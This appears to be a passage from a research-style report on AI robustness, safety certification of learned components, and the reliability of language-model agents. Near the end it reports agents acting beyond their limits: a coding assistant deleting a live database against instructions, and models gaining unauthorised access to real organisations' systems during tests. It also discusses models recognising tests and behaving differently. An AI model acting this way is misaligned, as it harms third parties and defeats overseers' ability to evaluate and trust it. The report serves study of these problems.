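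*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that users can still trick modern language models into fulfilling harmful requests, and that testers who attack models before release regularly miss failures. Adversarial training can't repair the missed failures before release.

### Training for the worst group

If developers know which groups of cases a model handles badly, they don't need an adversary to find them. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss in the worst group:

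min over θ of max over g of E_g[loss]

where E_g is the average over group g. The loss on any mixture of the groups can't exceed the loss in the worst one, so this also protects the model if the mix changes but the cases within each group do not, as when system B's subgroup grows.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show one on land. CelebA is the collection of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

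| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.0%, 66.4% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Group DRO alone helped little on two of the datasets. A large network can learn every training example, which brings the training loss close to zero in all groups and leaves the method almost nothing to improve. Stopping training early prevents this, so the method can give up some accuracy in easy groups to gain more in hard ones. Even with early stopping, error rates in the worst groups were 12% to 22%. Developers also had to define the groups and label every training example with its group.

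A related method treats whole environments, such as hospitals, as random draws from a larger population. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training a model to minimise a high quantile of its loss across environments, such as the level that the loss should stay below at 90% of hospitals. Confirming such a claim requires testing in many environments. To be 95% confident that the loss would be below the limit in at least 90% of new hospitals, testers need to find it below the limit in all of 29 randomly chosen hospitals, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

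### Learning what stays the same

Invariant learning uses differences between training environments to identify shortcuts. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated it with coloured digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). A digit's shape predicts the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test environment. Colour is the better clue in training, so an ordinary model relies on it and performs poorly in the test environment.

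Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features Φ that allow a single classifier w to be the best possible one in every training environment e:

w minimises loss_e(w ∘ Φ) for every e

Shape meets this condition, but colour fails it because the best classifier should give colour more weight in one environment than in the other. Colour would have met the condition too if it had been right 85% of the time in both training environments, so the method can reject only shortcuts whose reliability varies in the training data. The practical version also replaces the condition with an approximation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that this version can do worse than ordinary training in new environments, even on simple problems like this one.

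### The DomainBed comparison

Many papers had reported gains from such methods, but they used different networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks in all, each time holding out one domain for testing and training on the others. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. With the usual way of choosing settings, ordinary training scored 67.0%, IRM 66.0%, group DRO 65.5% and the best method 67.2%.

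On the coloured digits, IRM and ordinary training both scored 52% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the training domains. When they chose settings using labelled data from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM can therefore help, but developers without labels from the new environment may not be able to tell which settings work.

Some newer methods do better, but the training set-up can make a much larger difference than the method. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a method based on causal reasoning gains 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed datasets, while IRM scores about the same as ordinary training. Ordinary training scored only 62% in that paper on the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, because the researchers kept most of the network fixed. It scored 86% in the original DomainBed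 study, where researchers retrained a large network with careful tuning. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites another recent study in which better-tuned ordinary training beat all the latest specialised methods.

### Broader training data

Broad pre-training can help much more because it can make unfamiliar conditions familiar. CLIP, which matches images with text, became known for recognising objects in sketches and paintings, which models trained on photographs handle badly. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined a collection of 200 million web images of the kind used to train CLIP. At least 7.9% were sketches, paintings or similar pictures, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did much worse on sketches and paintings.

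If a model's training data contained sketches, its success at recognising sketches is poor evidence about conditions that the data did not cover, though this doesn't matter to someone who only needs it to recognise sketches. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides test images by whether the pre-trained model already matches them well with their correct labels. Methods for handling distribution shift did well on the images that the model already matched well and poorly on the rest.

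### Larger models

Results from 2025 and 2026 do not show that size alone closes the gap:

- In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger image classifiers were generally more robust to gradual changes of style and weather, partly because they were more accurate to begin with.
- In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds or the WILDS tumour slides, and only the first increase in size helped on satellite images. Classifiers that model what the images of each class look like were more robust, and the difference was not due to their size.
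- In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), overlaying text on images changed 25% of the answers of a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, but 39% of those of a model with 32 billion.
- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) proves that the shift a simplified language model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so tolerating twice the shift takes four times the capacity. Tests on 21 real models broadly agreed, with diminishing returns in very deep ones.

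### A lower failure rate still needs evidence

Training can lower a model's failure rate, but it doesn't show how low the rate is. If an adversary finds no more failures, there may still be some it can't find. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats estimating the remaining risk as a separate problem from adversarial training.

Researchers can't estimate the failure rate from the training examples either, since a model may have learned those cases without improving elsewhere. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that Redwood's filter fails less than 0.002% of the time would require testing it on about 150,000 new sentences without a failure.

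## How are safety-critical products that use machine learning certified?

Neither training nor ordinary testing can show that a model fails less than once in a billion uses. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices therefore also consider how engineers built the whole system, where people may use it, and what happens when the model is wrong before deciding whether a product is safe enough.

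### Why rules for ordinary software fit badly

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, relies on a chain of requirements. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and program, and then write the code. Reviewers check that all the code traces back to a requirement. Testers derive tests from the same requirements and check that the tests exercise all the code, because any code the tests miss may do something the requirements don't call for.

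A neural network lacks the last links of this chain. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives the example of a network with thousands of weights that nobody can trace to a requirement. The program that multiplies and adds the weights can still pass the old checks, but it would also pass them with weights that steered the aircraft off the runway. Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

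Software certification has never relied on a measured failure rate. According to a passage in DO-178C cited in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The standard instead requires stricter development and checking for more dangerous functions. Much of that checking is no longer meaningful when a component is learned.

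### From a failure limit to the parts

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA, work through a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. Engineers first ask what would happen if the function failed. The answer determines its design assurance level, and each level corresponds to an approximate failure limit:

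| Effect of a failure | Level | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 |

Wrong steering or loss of steering would be catastrophic, so the system is at level A. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, and each feeds a separate channel. An input filter blocks images unlike the training data, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. If all three channels disagree for ten cycles in a row, it must announce a failure.

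The study assigns levels to the parts but no failure rates. To see how engineers could divide up the limit, suppose that each flight lasts an hour, and allow the cameras and networks half of the one-in-a-billion limit. The system takes a majority vote, so it steers wrongly only if at least two channels make the same mistake. If each channel is wrong with probability p and the channels fail independently, the chance that two or more are wrong is about

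3p²

Setting this equal to half of one in a billion gives a p of about one in 77,000. Testers could demonstrate that value of p for one channel with about 232,000 failure-free landings, but they would need 6 billion if they tested the three channels as a single unit.

Voting doesn't help if the channels stop giving answers. When a filter blocks an unfamiliar image, it replaces a possibly wrong answer with no answer, and if this happens in all three channels, the aircraft loses its steering. The consequences depend on whether anyone can take over. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) analyses a camera system that guides an aircraft down to the runway. It classes undetected wrong guidance as major if a pilot is watching in clear daylight, but catastrophic if the aircraft lands itself. The pilot's presence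 therefore lowers the guidance function from level A to level C, which allows 10,000 times as many failures.

### When channels fail together

Suppose two channels are each wrong on one landing in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are wrong on one landing in a million. Now suppose all the errors happen in low sun, which occurs on 1% of landings, and each channel is wrong on 10% of those landings. Each channel's overall error rate is still one in 1,000, but both are wrong on 1% × 10% × 10% of landings, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

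In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why this happens. If e(x) is the probability that a channel is wrong in situation x, and two channels find the same situations difficult, then

P(both wrong) = p² + Var(e(x))

where p is the average of e(x). The variance is zero only if every situation is equally difficult. For channels that find different situations difficult, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later replaced the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. A camera that fails in low sun and a radar that fails in heavy rain can therefore do better together than two independent channels, as long as low sun and heavy rain don't coincide.

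Shared errors can also put the runway system over its budget. If 1% of each channel's errors affected all three channels, these errors alone would be about 260 times the vision system's allowance. The shared fraction would have to be below one in 26,000 to stay within it. Confirming that would take billions of landings, the same obstacle that Butler and Finelli found with separately written programs.

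The performance of the network that Paul and colleagues used is a good reason to expect shared errors. Its loss, a combined squared error in position and angle, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night, and night affects all three cameras at once. Combining successive images has a similar limitation. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to have one error in 1,000 hours. Averaging over many images lets a system tolerate more errors than that, but the same glare may affect every image in a landing.

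Regulators have been cautious about relaxing requirements on components because a system has redundancy. The car industry's rules let engineers build a function at the highest safety level from two sufficiently independent parts at a lower level. By contrast, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, does not lower the assurance level of a learned component merely because it belongs to a larger system.

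### Operating limits and training data

Engineers can also keep a system out of conditions it handles badly by defining an operational domain, the conditions in which the system may run, such as daylight, clear weather and certain types of runway. This rules out operation under some distribution shifts, but it only works if someone can tell when the system has left its domain. A pilot can easily recognise night, but may not notice that a repaired camera now produces slightly different colours.

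The training data have to match the domain. Balduzzi and colleagues plotted their images by the aircraft's position and found few that combined a steep approach with a large sideways error. Such approaches are dangerous, which is why there were so few examples and why the system needs to handle them. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that their data were not complete enough. In the runway study, a network trained only on afternoon images had a loss of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. Adding night images reduced the night loss by three quarters, though all the images came from one simulated runway.

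EASA calls the wider process learning assurance. Developers must document where their data came from, keep separate data for the final test, and show that the trained model works the same way on the aircraft's computer. They must also give a numerical bound on how well performance carries over to new data. Such bounds generally assume that the new data come from the same distribution, so their reliability depends on how accurately the domain is described.

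### Runtime assurance

A simple controller can limit the damage from a complicated one. In the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a learned controller runs the system while a monitor watches for states from which a simple backup controller couldn't recover. If the system is about to reach such a state, the backup takes over.

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v. If the backup takes t seconds to react and then brakes at rate a, it needs a distance of

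v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 50 metres. The learned controller may do anything until the gap shrinks to 50 metres, when the backup system applies the brakes. Engineers can certify the monitor and the brakes under the old rules without understanding the network, and the guarantee holds however unfamiliar the inputs become.

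The monitor still depends on correct assumptions about the physics. On ice, the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 210 metres to stop, so a monitor that assumes a dry road will act too late. The monitor must also know the distance to the obstacle. If a second neural network measures that distance, that network must be certified too, which is the original problem. AVSI, an aerospace research group, set out to answer open certification questions, including whether such monitors could work for machine learning in general.

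The backup also needs a safe action to take. An aircraft on approach can climb away and try again, and Balduzzi and colleagues' landing system includes a function to signal when it should. They assigned the monitoring functions to level A for autonomous landing, the same level as the guidance, because losing the monitor could also lead to a crash.

### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case combines all this evidence in a structured argument. It divides the main claim, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use, into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Paul and colleagues organise their argument around three properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route for software that existing standards don't suit:

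- **Intent**: the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do.
- **Correctness**: the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity**: anything in the system that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can point to the part of a network that a requirement doesn't call for. The study instead requires engineers to identify every way the component could fail, and to deal with each one either in the component or in the systems that use its output. The rule about three disagreeing channels is one result. But according to a footnote, it is hard to prove that a list of failures is complete, and a missing failure makes the argument incomplete in a way reviewers can't see.

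Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. Her critique draws on the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

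Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. Defenders such as Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby would require authors to record every serious doubt about a claim and explain how they resolved it, while independent reviewers try to refute the argument. They can also point out that a company following a checklist may be just as complacent, and that a written argument gives critics something to attack. This seems a fair reply to the charge of bias, although there is little experimental evidence that the remedies work. But small doubts about individual claims still add up. If a case depends on ten claims and assessors are 99% sure of each, they can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true, assuming the doubts are independent.

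### Aviation

As of December 2026, aviation has detailed proposals for learned components but no finished standard. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and opened them to comment for three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). EASA presents them as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released a draft of its third guidance paper, which covers systems that operate with no person present and systems that learn by trial and error, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

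EASA mainly requires applicants to follow a process and provide evidence from it, and does not set a single failure rate for all learned components. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants how they will detect drifting data, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after release. Changing the computer or software that runs the model requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid.

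The FAA's 2024 roadmap has no detailed rules. Instead, the agency agrees with each applicant on the evidence needed. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which engineers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. It treats learning systems as a research topic. Each new version of a frozen model needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often a company can update it. If conditions move outside the range the developer originally considered, the FAA would handle the change through its ordinary programme for aircraft in service.

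The two regulators are also helping industry to write a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that sets process objectives, which are stricter for more dangerous functions. The draft covers only models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze, and only up to level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, the standard is still a draft, and its target publication date has slipped from June to 31 December 2026.

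Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model. It wants more evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The FAA's approach is closer to the reliability claims that statisticians test, but neither approach has agreed guidance for levels A and B. The runway system therefore has no agreed route to certification, however good its safety case.

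For its trial with the FAA, Collins Aerospace chose a much less dangerous function, a small level D neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The FAA approved the company's method for showing compliance, which includes a description of the operating domain, the training data and process, and test results. Dubois expected the first European approvals to be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection (*EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

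### Road vehicles

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and neural network fail to recognise a pedestrian. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers redesign the system or restrict its use to address known hazards, and they test in varied conditions to find unknown ones. The manufacturer sets and justifies its own numerical target. After release, it has to watch for hazards it missed.

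ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds a process for learned components, including requirements for data, an argument that the component is safe, and new analysis when the model or its surroundings change. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a full safety case for a driverless vehicle but sets no mileage or failure rate that every vehicle must achieve. The company must keep the case up to date as the software and the roads change. It also tracks indicators tied to particular claims. For example, if its cars repeatedly passed school buses illegally, that would count against the claim that they obey traffic law.

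US federal law requires none of these standards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can investigate and order recalls afterwards. The EU approves automated vehicles before sale, and its 2022 rules set an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets this limit through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so the manufacturer also has to submit other evidence.

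### Medical devices

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. The company tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 with usable results, it detected 173 of the 198 cases of more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 other patients (90%). The 95% interval for the detection rate is about 82% to 92%.

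Missing one case in eight would be unacceptable for a level A function in an aircraft. But a negative result from IDx-DR comes with advice to be tested again in a year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. The FDA weighs benefits against risks for each product, so it requires measured performance but does not set one failure limit for all products. It authorised IDx-DR for only one model of camera. This rules out a change of camera, the kind of shift that made otherwise similar eye-disease networks perform differently in the study by D'Amour and colleagues.

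A manufacturer that expects to retrain its model or support a second camera can submit a predetermined change control plan, an option Congress wrote into law in 2022. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests that each new version must pass, and the risks involved. If the FDA approves it along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan generally need another review if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

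This lets a company respond to a shift in months instead of waiting for a new authorisation, but the tests in the plan have to account for repeated attempts. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tests ten of them on fresh samples, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical thresholds, but providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, for example through backups or other redundancy. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become future training data. A substantial change requires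 a new assessment unless the provider specified the change in the first one, an exception similar to the FDA's plans.

For aircraft and cars, the Act works mainly through the rules of their own regulators, which is why EASA is writing specifications. For other products, technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" more precisely, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the parts of the law they cover. Europe's standards bodies fell behind schedule, and the European Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the rules. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), Article 15 will now apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

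## How reliable are language-model agents in open environments?

IDx-DR answers one medical question about photographs from one model of camera. A language-model agent may have to book a trip, refund a customer or repair a program, and it chooses which web pages to open, which commands to run and which records to change.

This freedom makes agents much harder to certify. Their tasks are open-ended, so engineers can't list every acceptable result. Other people can change, without notice, the websites, databases and tools that an agent uses. An agent may also act differently when it repeats the same task. Turning off the random choice of words doesn't fully prevent this, because rounding in the model's calculations can still differ between runs.

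Failures also differ greatly in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, cites a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### How errors accumulate

If each step succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of completing n steps without an error is qⁿ. An agent with a 99.9% success rate per step completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time:

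0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete them 99% of the time, it could make an error in only about one step in 100,000.

An agent can do better if it repairs its own mistakes. If it notices and repairs a share r of them, the chance of finishing without a lasting error is

(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent repairs nine in ten of its errors, its chance of success rises from 37% to 90%. That repair rate is realistic for a programming task, where running the program can reveal a mistake. It is less realistic when the mistake is a payment or an email to the wrong person.

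An agent's errors may not be independent. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may make dozens of related mistakes. If all the errors fell in one run in ten, 90% of runs would be free of errors, even if the average error rate per step stayed the same. Testers therefore can't calculate the success rate on whole tasks from the success rate per step, and have to measure it directly.

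### Random failures and fixed failures

Suppose two agents both succeed in 90% of runs. The first has a 10% chance of failing on any task, while the second always fails on the same tenth of tasks. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen task eight times, the results differ greatly:

| Result | Random failures | Failures on fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A single run succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| All eight runs succeed | 43% | 90% |
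| At least one of the eight succeeds | 99.999999% | 90% |

An operator can identify the tasks an agent consistently fails and give them to a person. When failures are random, trying again helps, but only if someone can recognise a correct result and the failed attempts do no harm.

Real agents show a mixture of both. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give six identical results. But six successes are weak evidence that an agent is reliable on a task, since the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate on that task is still 39%.

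### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar kinds of actions, a similar order of actions and a similar cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
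| Predictability | Calibration, how well confidence separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how severe the violations are |

Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of

(2pₜ − 1)²

where pₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. The agent with random failures scores 0.64 and the agent with fixed failures scores 1.

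The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was.

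Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. All the models had low outcome consistency, so an agent that had solved a task once often failed when it tried again. Repeated runs used similar kinds of actions but in varying order. Most models handled failing tools and new data formats well, but some were less accurate on reworded requests. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Models got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

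Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. They calculate safety as 1 minus the product of how often violations occur and their average severity. An agent that does the most serious kind of damage in 1% of tasks therefore has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were each 0.80, including safety would raise its average to about 0.85. Recent models broke the rules less often, and most violations were mild. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

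Even the separate safety score understates severe failures. Its heaviest weight is only four times its lightest, while the loss from a deleted database may be thousands of times greater than that from a small overcharge. The sample is also small. If an agent completed all 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench without a violation, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate would be 2.3%, assuming independent runs. If violations depend entirely on the task, running each of the 26 tasks five times adds no information, and the bound rises to 11%.

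### How much the reliability score shows

The small rise in the score doesn't mean that failures stayed almost as common. Higher accuracy is a lower failure rate on these tasks.

The metrics are only partly independent of accuracy, although the paper describes them as independent. An agent that fails every task has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. If it improves until it succeeds half the time on every task, its consistency falls to 0. Some gains in ability can therefore lower the reliability score. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that result to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Most models were also close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which left little room for the overall score to rise.

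Rabanser and colleagues note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They therefore accept the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway only for a model that never fails. Their argument is a good reason to report the individual metrics but a weaker reason to combine them into one score, and they themselves advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their application. For example, a company that wants varied ideas from an agent may not want it to be consistent.

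The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5. The study ran each benchmark with only one set of software around the model and used a language model to judge safety violations. It also excludes deliberate attacks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds robustness to such attacks, including prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an agent instructions to carry out an unauthorised task. Pan and colleagues would also measure recoverability and governability in systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

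Errors in a benchmark can also distort measured reliability. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents were more accurate and better calibrated on these tasks than on the full set, because some of their confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It estimates a task's length as the time a human expert would take, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

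According to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes.

These figures can't establish how agents perform at stricter levels. METR's curve assumes that

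ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · ln(h / t)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The two published horizons determine β, so we can extend the curve to 99%. Another possible assumption is that errors accumulate at a constant rate, as in the calculation with 1,000 steps:

| Horizon | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, METR's estimate | 2 h 17 min | 14 h 30 min |
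| 80%, METR's estimate | 25 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 80%, with a constant error rate | 44 min | 4 h 40 min |
| 99%, extending METR's curve | 29 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 99%, with a constant error rate | 2 min | 13 min |

Assuming a constant error rate gives 80% horizons that are much too long, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, probably because agents fail some short tasks every time, whatever their error rate per step. Extending METR's curve to 99% reliability implausibly gives Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger model, a shorter horizon than GPT-5. The comparison between the models is rough because METR added tasks between the two estimates, but the 99% horizons depend more on the assumed curve than on the data.

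The shape of the curve relating task length to reliability is uncertain. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Giving an agent a 3-minute task instead of a 30-minute one may therefore make it little more reliable.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, showing 99% success at one task length takes about 300 different tasks without a failure, which is more than Fithian's 228 tasks of all lengths.

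Even the 50% horizons are uncertain for strong models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a later estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough for the model. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly affected their rate of growth.

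METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential progress on some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

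### When a model recognises a test

Estimating a system's reliability from tests requires assuming that it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. But a capable model may notice signs of a test, such as an artificial website or an implausible request. In one experiment that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran and listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name.

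Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests without a failure, which would normally show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If it recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 3,000 are evidence about real use, and they show only that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If it recognised every test, the results would put no upper limit on its failure rate in real use, however many tests it passed. Testers rarely know what share of the tests a model recognised. The tests it didn't recognise may also be unrepresentative, because dangerous situations are probably harder to imitate convincingly than ordinary ones.

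If every test contains a recognisable sign and no real task does, the distribution shift is extreme. The total variation distance between the test and real-task distributions is 1, and reweighting the test cases cannot correct for the shift because they all contain the sign.

### Agents that acted on real systems

Incidents in 2026 showed that confusing tests with reality can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's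 GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI found no real-world harm from them.

Anthropic concluded that, in the most serious of its four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Mistaking reality for a simulation doesn't explain every case, however, since another model recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

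Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. In later simulations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Newer models do not always behave better, as UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

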